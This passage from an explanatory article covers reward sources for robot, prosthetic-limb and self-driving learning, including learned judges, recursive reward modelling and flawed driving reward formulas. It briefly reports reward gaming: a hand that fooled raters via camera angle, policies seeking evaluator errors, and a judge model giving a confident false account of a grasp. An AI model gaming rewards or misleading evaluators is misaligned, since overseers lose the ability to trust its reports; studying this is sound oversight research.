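The correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance comes from the same simulations. The judges were the original vision-language model and copies of the reward model saved at different stages of training. Their quality therefore varied widely, which makes a strong correlation easier to find.

### Twenty-two judges and two real tasks

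To compare judges, Lee and colleagues assembled a test set of 2,831 episodes, each checked by a person, and ran 22 models on it, including their own two. The table gives the average error, in levels, for some of the models.

| Model | All sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, before training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
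| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Lowest-ranked model | 1.607 | 1.443 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because it helped to make and filter the labels. The people who checked the labels could also see its written reasons for accepting each one. On RoboArena, where the original scores came from people, it did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL. The general-purpose models in the test date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

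A judge's error can vary widely between sources of recordings, which an average doesn't show. RoboReward's error was 0.10 levels on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on recordings of two arms handling a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained specifically for robotics, ranked eleventh.

Lee and colleagues then used the judges to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to it. For comparison, a person watched each attempt and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. These are the success rates over 20 trials.

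| Source of the reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly beat the Gemini model and came fairly close to the person, but 20 trials are too few to tell how close. On the monkey task, the 95 per cent interval for the person's lead runs from about −4 to 54 percentage points.

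The experiment also shows that marking success can take little human time. Each policy practised for 6,000 steps in attempts of at most 70 steps, so the person had to mark at least 86 attempts per task. Even at half a minute each, 86 marks take 43 minutes, so an automatic judge saves less than an hour of labelling on a short task like this. The saving grows when a robot needs thousands of attempts or engineers want to train it on hundreds of tasks.

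Some of the Gemini model's errors would be obvious to anyone watching. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging in the air above the towel.

### Labels from the clock

Other judges get their progress scores from time. In a successful recording, later images usually show a task closer to completion, so the time at which an image occurs can serve as its label. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained their judge, VLAC, to compare two images from the same recording. Its label is the time between them divided by the time that remained after the first:

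progress = (time of second image − time of first image) ÷ (end − time of first image)

In a ten-second video, going from second 4 to second 7 covers three of the six remaining seconds, so the label is 50 per cent. Swapping the images makes the label negative, which teaches the model to recognise lost progress.

On four real tasks, including sweeping up rubbish and scooping rice, VLAC's rewards raised a robot's success rate from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts. VLAC also determined when each attempt was complete. But the policy had started from nearly 100 demonstrations people gave by remote control. In further runs, people also helped during training, for example by moving the robot to positions where it often failed. Average success was 88 per cent without this help and between 93 and 98 per cent with it, but each figure comes from only ten trials per task.

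VLAC may depend heavily on familiar surroundings. Liang and colleagues tested it on recordings of successful attempts from laboratories whose data none of the judges had trained on. The correlation between its scores and the time elapsed was 0.17, compared with 0.94 for their own model, Robometer. But they gave VLAC no example of the task, and an example had greatly improved its scores in Zhai and colleagues' tests.

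Time is a poor label for a failed attempt, because the robot may get halfway and then undo its work, so Robometer also learns from comparisons. Each comparison pairs a success with a failure at the same task, a video that matches the instruction with one that does not, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. The better video is already known in each case, so nobody has to compare the two. Liang and colleagues tested how well the judge ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. The judge scored 0.31 with time labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added and 0.64 once the comparisons included real failures.

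In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 24 sources, took 11 evenly spaced images from each recording, and labelled them from 0 to 1 in order of time. The resulting judge was not very accurate, with estimates off by 0.302 on average. If the test images were spread evenly over the 11 labels, always answering 0.5 would have given an average error of only 0.27. Part of the judge's error may come from the labels, which rise with time even when a robot pauses and makes no progress.

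The judge was still useful for training. In simulation, its rewards raised a policy's success rate from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent, while the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7 per cent. Under the same conditions, Robometer raised it to 57.4 per cent and RoboReward lowered it to 53.4 per cent. These differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

Wu and colleagues got larger gains on real robots by using the judge to select which attempts to imitate. A robot made 60 attempts at each of four tasks, and the policy then trained on the parts with high scores. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 46.7 to 61.7 per cent for opening a drawer. When they used the original Qwen3-VL to select attempts instead, success on the drawer task fell to 18.3 per cent.

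None of these methods does away with people. They mostly move the human work from scoring to recording.

| Judge | Where its labels come from | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Demonstrations, failures made from them, and human scores | Recorded demonstrations, scored real attempts and checked the test set |
| Robometer | Time order and comparisons | Recorded demonstrations and put objects back between attempts |
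| VLAC | Time order in over 4,000 hours of video | Recorded the video, gave nearly 100 demonstrations for the policy and sometimes helped during training |
| Large Reward Models | Time order in recordings from 24 sources | Recorded demonstrations |

Zhang and colleagues list several remaining weaknesses. Judges often miss small changes, such as a grip that is starting to slip, and they lose track of long tasks in which similar-looking moments recur. Many also assume that progress is steady, so a robot carefully lining up a plug may look as if it is doing nothing. A car waiting for a safe gap would raise the same problem.

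Speed is another limitation. Wu and colleagues' judge took 0.36 seconds to score progress, so they queried it once every ten steps and reused the score in between. An arm that acts 200 times a second would take 72 steps while waiting for one score. The judge is only about twice as fast as the person who needed 0.8 seconds per frame in Pong. Its advantage over a person is that engineers can run many copies at once. At 0.36 seconds each, the 650 billion state-action pairs in Waymo's driverless miles would take one graphics card about 7,400 years to score, but 7,400 cards could score them in about a year.

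### Rewards that need no judge

If a sensor or a program can check the result, engineers don't need a judge. The formula that rewarded the simulated arm for reaching its target angles was one such check.

Language models can now write these programs. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that turn a task description into reward code, including Eureka, which revises the code based on how well a policy learns from it. For "put the cup on the shelf", the program might give a reward when the cup is touching the shelf and the gripper is open. Engineers can read and correct such a rule, which they cannot do with a neural network. But a cup lying on its side would also pass, because the rule doesn't check whether the cup is upright. Outside a simulator, the program also needs a way to locate the cup.

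Checks on the final result have another drawback, which is that they say nothing about the steps along the way. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, studied this in programs that operate a computer through its screen. People had written a script for each task that checked whether the program had succeeded. Wang and colleagues added a reward model that judges each step three times, giving +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. The reward for a step is

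R = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃) ÷ 3

where O is +1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, and S₁ to S₃ are the three judgements.

The reward model learns at the same time as the policy, and each of its judgements receives a reward of R × S. Suppose the attempt succeeded and the judgements of one step were +1, +1 and −1. Then R is 1.33, so the two positive judgements receive 1.33 each and the negative one receives −1.33. If the attempt had failed, R would be −0.67 and only the negative judgement would receive a positive reward. The average of the three judgements can never outweigh O, so the final check always determines whether positive or negative judgements are rewarded. A good step in a failed attempt therefore trains the reward model to judge that step negatively, but over many attempts good steps should appear more often in successes.

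After this training, Wang and colleagues used only the reward model to train a policy. It learned better than a policy that received only the scripts' verdicts. For long tasks, a model trained to judge each step can therefore provide more useful rewards than a correct check of the result. The reward model had learned from the scripts' verdicts, so people still had to write scripts for the training tasks, but the experiment suggests that they may not have to write one for every later task.

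This result seems to conflict with the robot experiment, in which human success marks did better than RoboReward. But RoboReward scored only complete attempts, so the policy got no information about individual steps to offset RoboReward's mistakes. RoboReward had also not been trained on the two tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues' reward model had been trained on the kind of task it judged.

### What is left for people

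People still have to decide what counts as good behaviour. RoboReward's scale is based only on the final state of an attempt, so a jerky movement and a smooth one get the same score if both put the cup in the right place. The scale also treats some requirements as minor, so a robot that puts the right object in the right place but disturbs the cloth underneath loses only one level. An amputee who cares most about natural movement would need different rules.

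People also have to supply the reference set that engineers use to test a judge. Without it, engineers could only compare judges with one another. Lee and colleagues had one person check each episode and discarded the episode if that person rejected its labels. This keeps bad labels out, but it may also remove difficult cases, which would make the judges look more accurate than they are.

Each new task needs new human labels, because a judge's accuracy on familiar tasks is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. Before training starts, people could score 100 attempts in 12 minutes, at seven seconds per attempt.

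People can spend their remaining time on disputed cases. For example, engineers could run two judges on 10,000 attempts and send people only the attempts whose scores differ by two levels or more. If that happens in 5 per cent of attempts, people have to watch 500 clips, which takes about an hour. A judge could also flag attempts it cannot score, perhaps because the gripper hides the object. Zhang and colleagues warn that a judge that always returns a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low. People also need to watch a random sample of the rest, in case both judges make the same mistake.

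### When people cannot judge the behaviour

All of this assumes that a person can settle a disputed case by looking at it, which isn't always true. The robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball fooled people because of the camera angle, and hardly anyone could tell from a map and a timetable whether a new bus network is better than the old one.

Leike and colleagues (2018) propose *recursive reward modelling* for such tasks. People first train helpers on narrower tasks that people can judge, then use the helpers to judge the harder task. In one of their examples, few people could compare two computer chip designs directly, but helpers could estimate each chip's speed, heat output and vulnerability to attack. A person would use these estimates to choose the better design, and those choices would train the reward model for the system that designs the chips. If a helper's own task is too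 hard to judge, people train further helpers for it in the same way.

For the bus network, one helper might predict waiting times and another might list the areas that lose their service. The person would still weigh a longer walk for some passengers against a shorter wait for others. The method's main attraction is that the person keeps control of the values while the helpers supply the facts.

One objection is that errors can build up. Suppose that each level of helpers passes on a correct judgement 95 per cent of the time and that no level corrects the mistakes of the one below. After five levels, 77 per cent of judgements would be correct. People could raise this figure by checking the helpers' work at each level, but a policy that searches for high rewards will tend to find the cases in which the helpers are wrong.

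The time people spend could also grow quickly. If every task needs three helpers and there are three levels of them, people have to train 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 helpers. At 5,000 comparisons per helper and four seconds per comparison, this takes about 217 hours. Sharing helpers between tasks would reduce the total.

A more basic doubt is whether every judgement can be divided into parts. Each bus route may look sensible even if the network as a whole leaves passengers stranded between connections. A helper can check for missed connections if someone thinks to look for them, but people are most likely to overlook problems in tasks they don't understand.

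Some recent results bear on these objections, though none tests them fully. Liang and colleagues divided a longer robot task into two stages and had Robometer judge each stage separately. Success rose from 20 to 70 per cent, so judging a task in parts can work. Dividing the task did not help when RoboReward was the judge. Success stayed at 20 per cent, partly because RoboReward did not reliably detect when to move on to the next stage.

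The people who checked Lee and colleagues' test set saw GPT-5 mini's reasons next to each video, which is a simple form of assisted evaluation. Because everyone saw them, it is impossible to tell whether the reasons helped people notice errors or persuaded them to accept wrong labels.

The Gemini model's mistakes show why persuasion is a risk. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the attempt in which the drawer stayed shut, it wrote that the gripper's fingers had closed around the handle and dragged the box along. The rest of the description was accurate, including the label on a can in the background. The video showed that the gripper had never grasped the handle, but someone who read only the description would probably have rewarded the failure.

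Asking a helper several times does not necessarily solve this. Wang and colleagues prove that averaging many independent judgements separates steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones only if p₊ + p₋ is greater than 1. p₊ is the chance that the helper judges a step in a successful attempt positive, and p₋ is the chance that it judges a step in a failed attempt negative. With p₊ = 0.7 and p₋ = 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and more judgements help. But if the helper reports the same nonexistent grasp nearly every time, p₋ might be 0.1. The sum is then 0.8, and repeating the question makes the wrong answer look more certain.

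People could have judged the behaviour in all these experiments by watching it. A stronger test of recursive reward modelling would use tasks that experts can check but ordinary raters cannot, and measure how often the raters reach the experts' verdict with and without helpers.

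## How prosthetic limbs get their rewards now

Since Pilarski and colleagues trained their simulated arm with key presses in 2011, researchers have tried two main replacements. One is to calculate the reward from how closely the limb follows a target movement, so that people only have to supply the target. The other is to let the wearer try different settings and choose the ones that feel best.

Many artificial limbs do not learn from rewards. According to *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance* (2025), advanced arm prostheses often use pattern recognition, in which a classifier predicts the intended movement from muscle signals. When the classifier is wrong, the user usually has to adjust by trial and error. For powered legs, a specialist called a prosthetist often adjusts the controller by hand, which *Human-prosthesis cooperation* describes as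 slow, laborious and possibly inaccurate.

### An intact arm teaches the artificial one

For a prosthetic arm, the wearer's sound arm can supply the target. Vasan (2017), in *Teaching a Powered Prosthetic Arm with an Intact Arm Using Reinforcement Learning*, first tried this with three able-bodied people and a robotic arm fixed to a desk. Muscle signals from one of the person's upper arms moved the robot's elbow. On the other hand the person wore a motion-capture glove, which recorded what the robot's wrist and hand should be doing at the same moment. The robot had to learn to bend its wrist, rotate it, and open and close its hand. Each of these three joints had its own reward at every step:

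reward = −|target angle − actual angle|

If the wrist should be at 0.5 radians and is at 0.3, the reward is −0.2.

Each person demonstrated the movement for at least five minutes. The robot then practised for 45 minutes on a replay of the recording, with nobody present. It updated every 40 milliseconds, so it received 67,500 rewards per joint, none of which required human judgement. After about 30 minutes the robot followed the demonstrated movement closely, apart from occasional jumps when the target changed suddenly.

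The movement was a biceps curl, chosen so that each elbow position had only one correct position for the wrist and hand. In daily life, the same elbow position may require different wrist and hand positions for holding a cup, turning a key or shaking hands. Vasan also tried adding a camera so that the software could tell three objects apart. The software learned to predict the right movement for each object, but it did not control the arm, and Vasan expected the predictions to fail if the lighting changed or someone moved the object.

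One person with an above-elbow amputation also took part and gave about 20 minutes of demonstrations. The robot learned to rotate its wrist and to open and close its hand, but not to bend its wrist. In this person's recordings, wrist bending had no clear relationship to the muscle signals, so even a good reward could not teach the robot that movement.

### When the muscle signals drift

Vasan retested one of the trained controllers a week later. It still produced roughly the right movement but overshot considerably in places. Vasan attributes this partly to changes in signal strength and sensor position. Fatigue can also alter the signals.

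Drift is a problem for any reward model that takes muscle signals as part of the state, because the same reading may mean something different the next day, and then the old labels no longer fit. A reward based only on joint angles avoids this, because a wrist that is 0.2 radians off target is equally wrong on both days. Engineers can keep that reward and recalibrate only the *decoder*, the software that turns muscle signals into intended movements. *Myoelectric Control for Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (2026) recommends calibrating the decoder before tuning anything else, and lists as an open question whether a decoder can work across users, tasks and sessions with little calibration per person.

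Recalibration can use reinforcement learning. In *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment* (2024), a decoder learned first from a fixed recording of muscle signals, then from the signals of people playing a purpose-built game. The game training made it significantly more accurate when people used it in real time.

### A knee that adjusts its own settings

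The most developed work on legs comes from the groups of Helen Huang and Jennie Si. Their learner does not move the knee directly. An ordinary controller does that by making the motor behave like a spring with a damper:

torque = stiffness × (resting angle − knee angle) − damping × speed of the knee

Each stride has four phases, and each phase has its own stiffness, resting angle and damping, for a total of 12 settings. *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2020) introduced PICE, a method that learns how to change these settings. The state is the difference between the knee's movement and a target taken from able-bodied walking, and the action is a change to the settings.

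Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, applied PICE to the Power Knee, a commercial prosthesis made by Össur, where two of the researchers work. The learner could change only the four settings that a prosthetist would normally adjust. After every six strides, it received

reward = −(sum of squared errors + 0.3 × sum of squared changes to the settings)

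The errors are in four knee angles: the most bent and the straightest while the foot is on the ground, and the same two while it swings forward. Suppose the knee should bend to 63 degrees in the swing but reaches only 53 after the learner changes one setting by 0.1. Ten degrees counts as 0.5 on the researchers' scale, so if the other three angles are right, the reward is −(0.5² + 0.3 × 0.1²) = −0.253.

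Three able-bodied people wore the knee on an adapter strapped to a bent leg. They walked up and down a five-metre walkway, and one of them repeated the test with a second target. All four trials reached their target after 8 to 18 adjustments, or 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking, without anyone having to judge the results. The learner made only about five decisions a minute, compared with 200 a second for the simulated arm, which largely explains why it needed so little data.

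The learner had also been trained before the trials, on a recording of another able-bodied person walking on a treadmill through 150 random adjustments, which would take about half an hour at the same pace. The resulting policy succeeded in three of the four trials before the learner was due to update it. So people with similar walking styles may be able to share a tuning policy even if they want different targets. It is unknown whether this extends to amputees, whose walking varies more.

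These four minutes are not directly comparable with the five hours that Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues cite for one approach to manual tuning. That approach, described in *Configuring a Powered Knee and Ankle Prosthesis for Transfemoral Amputees*, covered five activities on a leg with 140 settings, of which 24 needed tuning. Le, Posh and colleagues (2026) report in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* that a prosthetist needs about 20 minutes and 8 to 13 rounds of adjustment with a newer interface, the subject of *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control*. Nobody has yet had a prosthetist and PICE tune the same Power Knee for the same people.

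Reaching the target also does not guarantee good walking. With the second target, which had the knee bend less during the swing, the wearer's steps became less regular. The researchers suspect that the wearer felt the toe passing too close to the ground. One way to personalise the target is to copy the movement of the wearer's other knee. *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis* (2021) reports tests of this approach in simulation and with two able-bodied people. However, the sound leg adapts to the prosthesis, so the target changes while the algorithm is still learning to match it.

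### Keeping the bad attempts in simulation

A learning algorithm has to try settings that turn out to be poor, and a poor setting on a prosthetic leg can cause a fall. In two of the four Power Knee trials, the wearer stumbled early on while wearing a safety harness, and the settings recovered within one adjustment.

Le and colleagues tested a learner that explored more freely, working with three above-knee amputees and a leg with a powered knee and ankle. The learner had to find 24 numbers that determine how the stiffness, damping and resting angle of both joints change while the foot is on the ground. The reward was again a formula, which favoured smooth changes, enough damping, and joint angles and torques close to those of able-bodied walkers.

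When the learner practised directly on the wearers, two of the three ended up walking clearly worse by this measure. One of them stopped after 35 of the planned 50 short bouts because of discomfort.

The alternative was to move the practice into a simulator. Each person walked for three minutes with the standard controller while sensors on the leg recorded hip movement and ground forces. The simulator replayed these recordings and calculated only how the artificial knee and ankle would respond to new settings. This assumes that people move their hips in much the same way whatever the leg does. Le and colleagues checked this on the real leg and found that the thigh's movement varied far less between controllers than the knee's and ankle's. They tested only level walking at one speed.

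The learner practised in the simulator for 16 to 29 hours, and each person then tried 25 of the resulting controllers. The best one was always among the simulator's top five, so future wearers might need to try only those, which would take about three minutes. The best controller's total penalty was 42 to 59 per cent smaller than the standard controller's. This is a real gain for amputees, but the researchers measured it with the same formula they had used for training, and did not ask whether the wearers preferred the new controller.

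The results also show that the choice of controller depends on the reward formula. For one participant, an engineer who rewarded only the knee angle would have chosen the controller that matched the able-bodied angle best. That controller did so badly on everything else that its total penalty was 33.7, compared with 9.5 for the standard controller.

### Letting the wearer choose

No reward formula includes how the device feels to the wearer. The wearer can sense a tug at the hip or a moment of imbalance that an observer would miss, which makes them a better judge than the people who scored videos of arms. Most recent work on using the wearer's judgment involves *exoskeletons*, powered frames that people wear to help them move their own limbs.

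Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, had eight healthy people compare patterns of assistance from a hip exoskeleton. Each pattern had six features, such as the strength and timing of the push. Wearers walked for 20 seconds with one pattern, five seconds with no help and 20 seconds with the other, then said which they preferred. After 12 comparisons, the software had fitted a personal reward:

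reward = w₁ × feature 1 + … + w₆ × feature 6

It used the same kind of choice formula as the reward models fitted to pairs of clips. Most wearers later chose their preferred pattern over an altered one, but four did not when the altered pattern built up the push at a different speed. The formula is also too simple to represent a wearer who likes a medium push, because if a stronger push raises the reward, the strongest push always scores best.

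*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible model. It can peak anywhere in the range, and it estimates its own uncertainty, which the software uses to choose the next pair. Five able-bodied people set six parameters with 20 comparisons in sessions of about 21 minutes. They then chose the result over a random pattern 90.7 per cent of the time. However, a random pattern is a weak baseline, and the participants had to repeat the procedure for each walking speed.

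*User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used no reward model. Eleven healthy people adjusted four timings themselves with a thumbstick while they walked, without an algorithm to guide them. They were satisfied after 10.9 minutes on average, having typically tried about 30 settings. Any automatic method for tuning so few parameters has to beat this manual result.

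The same study shows why a personal judgement can be useful. Preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5 per cent of a stride. But when the researchers moved each person's timings by up to 8 per cent, the energy used in walking did not change significantly, so a reward based on energy use would have done little to distinguish between these settings.

Wearers are still learning to use the device while they judge its settings, so a setting may feel better simply because they have had more practice by the time they try it. Schäfer and colleagues tested people who had never used an exoskeleton, and they cite an earlier study in which people needed about 109 minutes of walking to adapt fully, so a preference recorded after 11 minutes may not last. Wearers also reported feeling less in control of their walking with the motors helping than with the motors idle, even though they had chosen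 the settings.

| Study | Participants | What guided the tuning | Time or judgements per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasan | 3 able-bodied, 1 amputee | Distance from the other arm's movement | 5 to 20 minutes of demonstration | Learned three joint movements, or two for the amputee |
| Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues | 3 able-bodied | Distance from target knee angles | 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking | Reached the target in all four trials |
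| Le and colleagues | 3 amputees | Similarity to able-bodied walking | 3 minutes of recording, then 25 test controllers | Penalty 42 to 59% below the standard controller's |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 healthy | Comparisons | 12 comparisons, at least 9 minutes | Most kept to their choice, with exceptions |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | 5 able-bodied | Comparisons | 20 comparisons, about 21 minutes | Beat a random pattern 90.7% of the time |
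| Schäfer and colleagues | 11 healthy | The wearer's own adjustments | About 30 settings, 10.9 minutes | 16.6% less energy than with the motors idle |

None of these studies compared its result with a prosthetist's tuning of the same device on the same people. The three preference-based studies all tested healthy people with two working legs, so their results may not carry over to amputees. Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues point out that automatic searches for the best settings have saved exoskeleton users energy but have not outperformed generic settings for people with prostheses, probably because users keep adapting.

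### Half an hour of one person's time

A prosthesis has one wearer, so there is no crowd of contractors to share the labelling. Suppose that person gives 30 minutes to comparisons at four seconds each, the pace at which people compared clips of simulated robots:

30 × 60 ÷ 4 = 450 labels

At four seconds per comparison, half an hour gives 450 comparisons, well over half of the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots. But four seconds is only enough for comparing clips on a screen, which can show whether an arm's reach looks natural but not whether a leg feels stable. Ramella and colleagues needed 45 seconds for each pair, which gives 40 comparisons in half an hour.

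By a rough calculation, 40 comparisons can determine at most 12 settings if each setting has ten levels that the wearer can tell apart. Picking the right level takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, and a comparison gives at most one bit. Reaching 12 would require a wearer who never makes a mistake and software that always asks the best possible question. If the wearer needs separate settings for three walking speeds, the limit is four settings per speed.

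Testing the reward model uses up labels too. If engineers set aside 50 of the 450 screen comparisons and the model gets 80 per cent of them right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy is about 11 percentage points either way. With 10 of the 40 walking comparisons and the same accuracy, the interval is about 25 points either way, which is too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Longer sessions would provide more labels, but wearers get tired. Liu, Li and colleagues gave their participants a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking.

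So a wearer's judgements can plausibly tune a handful of settings on a controller that already works, but they cannot build one from scratch. In *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026), a study done entirely in simulation, a virtual user learned to move a hand through a muscle-signal decoder. Starting from scratch, it took about 260 million steps to get within 5 per cent of its best performance. At 200 steps a second, a real arm would have to move continuously for 15 days to complete that many, and a person labelling every step at 0.8 seconds each would need more than six years. Starting from a policy that had already learned an earlier stage of the task still took 162 million steps.

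A reward model trained on 450 labels could in theory score that many steps, but there is little evidence yet that this works for a device worn on the body. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey, finds that few exoskeleton studies have used preferences to train policies with many parameters. A prosthetic hand would also have to practise in a simulator that simulates grip and weight accurately, to avoid dropping real cups.

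## How self-driving cars get their rewards now

A growing number of self-driving systems learn in two stages. First, a neural network learns to imitate recorded human driving. It turns camera images into a *trajectory*, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Engineers then refine the network with other kinds of feedback. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this second stage *post-training*. Rewards in this stage often rate a whole trajectory instead of a single steering command. This leaves far fewer things to score, but somebody still has to decide what makes one trajectory better than another.

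### Formulas that favour a crash

Engineers traditionally write the reward by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and presents eight checks for faulty rewards. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car, yet seven of the nine rewards that could be tested gave the crash a higher return.

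One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator. The car earned 1 point for every metre of progress and lost only 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress would offset it. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway earned 501 points and staying parked earned none, so even a terrible driver had no reason to stay off the road. The car still had a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ended the journey and it would miss the points for the other half.

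Another reward, for turning at a junction, passed this check. The car lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a good turn takes four seconds and that the attempt ends after 20. The returns are then

successful turn: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8

crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

never moving: −100 × 0.01 = −1

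The next check asks how often the car could crash before driving became no better than staying put. If p is the proportion of attempts that succeed, the two are equal when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p = 0.835

That is about five successful turns for every crash. Each turn is roughly 20 metres long, so one crash every 110 metres is acceptable under this reward. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, one crash every 1.02 kilometres is acceptable. That rate is about 2,000 times the one Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers.

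A larger penalty would correct this, but in the junction reward it would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 to bring the acceptable crash rate down to that of those drunk teenagers. A policy trained from scratch with that penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training, or starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well. Imitating human drivers first is one way to get such a policy.

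Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or steering straight, instead of results. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward adjusted it by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and situations used for tuning.

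Even progress is hard to define. If half a journey earns half the points, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every consequence in money, so that people can interpret and debate the weights. They add that engineers can apply the same checks to a learned reward model by comparing its scores for a crash, a parked car and a successful trip.

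### Scores that a collision can cancel

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers used a score that multiplies instead of only adding. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on recorded drives, introduced the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS. The car proposes a four-second trajectory, a simulator works out where it would lead, and the score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1. An extended version, EPDMS, adds four more parts. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists these roles and weights:

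| Part | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| No collision that is the car's fault (NC) | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| Staying on the drivable area (DAC) | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| Driving in the right direction | – | Multiplier |
| Obeying traffic lights | – | Multiplier |
| Progress along the route (EP) | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision, a measure of near misses (TTC) | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
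| Comfort (C) | Weight 2 | Weight 2, and also compares the plan with the car's recent motion |
| Keeping to the lane | – | Weight 2 |
| Extended comfort | – | Weight 2 |

Suppose a car turns left smoothly and quickly but comes too close to an oncoming van. It gets full marks for progress and comfort but none for time to collision, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.58. A slower turn that makes 60 per cent of the possible progress but stays far enough from the van scores (3 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.83. A turn that hits the van scores 0, even if it is smooth.

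PDMS therefore passes the first of Knox and colleagues' checks, because a car that stays still can score 0.58 and a crash scores 0. It does much worse on the second, because a policy that makes a perfect turn 60 per cent of the time and crashes the other 40 per cent averages 0.60, which beats standing still. This comparison holds only where NAVSIM's reference planner would have moved at least five metres, since otherwise the score ignores progress. Even so, multiplying the score by zero makes a crash the worst result of one attempt but does not lower the average score enough when a policy crashes often.

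EPDMS also removes the penalty for a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one. This avoids penalising a car for crossing a line to get round an obstacle, but it can also leave a mistake unpenalised because the human made it too.

Both scores are convenient rewards because a computer can calculate them for any number of trajectories. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) names two planners, ReCogDrive and NoRD, whose developers trained them on PDMS. Testing such a planner on PDMS measures how well it learned the formula. Small differences in PDMS are also hard to interpret, because 18 of the 21 systems with a PDMS result in Yang and colleagues' survey score between 89 and 92 out of 100.

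The simulation leaves out much of what makes driving difficult. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that in the original version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and the planner cannot revise its plan. A driver who would have braked hard for the turning car therefore keeps going in the simulation. If the gap is large enough not to count as a near miss, the score does not reflect the driver's annoyance. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lets the traffic react and adds a second stage, but each plan still covers only four seconds.

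### People score the rarest moments

Waymo's researchers turned to human judgement for situations that such formulas handle badly. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recordings of rare and difficult moments on the road, each 20 seconds long. They explain that PDMS needs the position and future path of everything the car might hit, which is impractical for a flock of birds. PDMS also penalises a car for leaving the road, even when that may be safest.

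Software searched Waymo's driving logs for these moments, using rules for situations such as roadworks that close a route, cyclists losing control, and emergency vehicles blocking the road. Gemini, Google's language model, helped to find unusual objects. In a test on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. People then discarded about 70 per cent of those, leaving 0.03 per cent of the original miles.

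The scoring itself had four steps:

1. A rater watched the recording and marked the moment when the car had to make an important decision, such as whether to brake or swerve.
2. A model that predicts motion generated up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment. Software reduced these to a varied selection, usually fewer than 12.
3. The rater picked three, including at least one that was good driving.
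4. Each of the three started with 10 points. The rater took off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. These deductions added up, and the rater could take off more if there were several faults at once.

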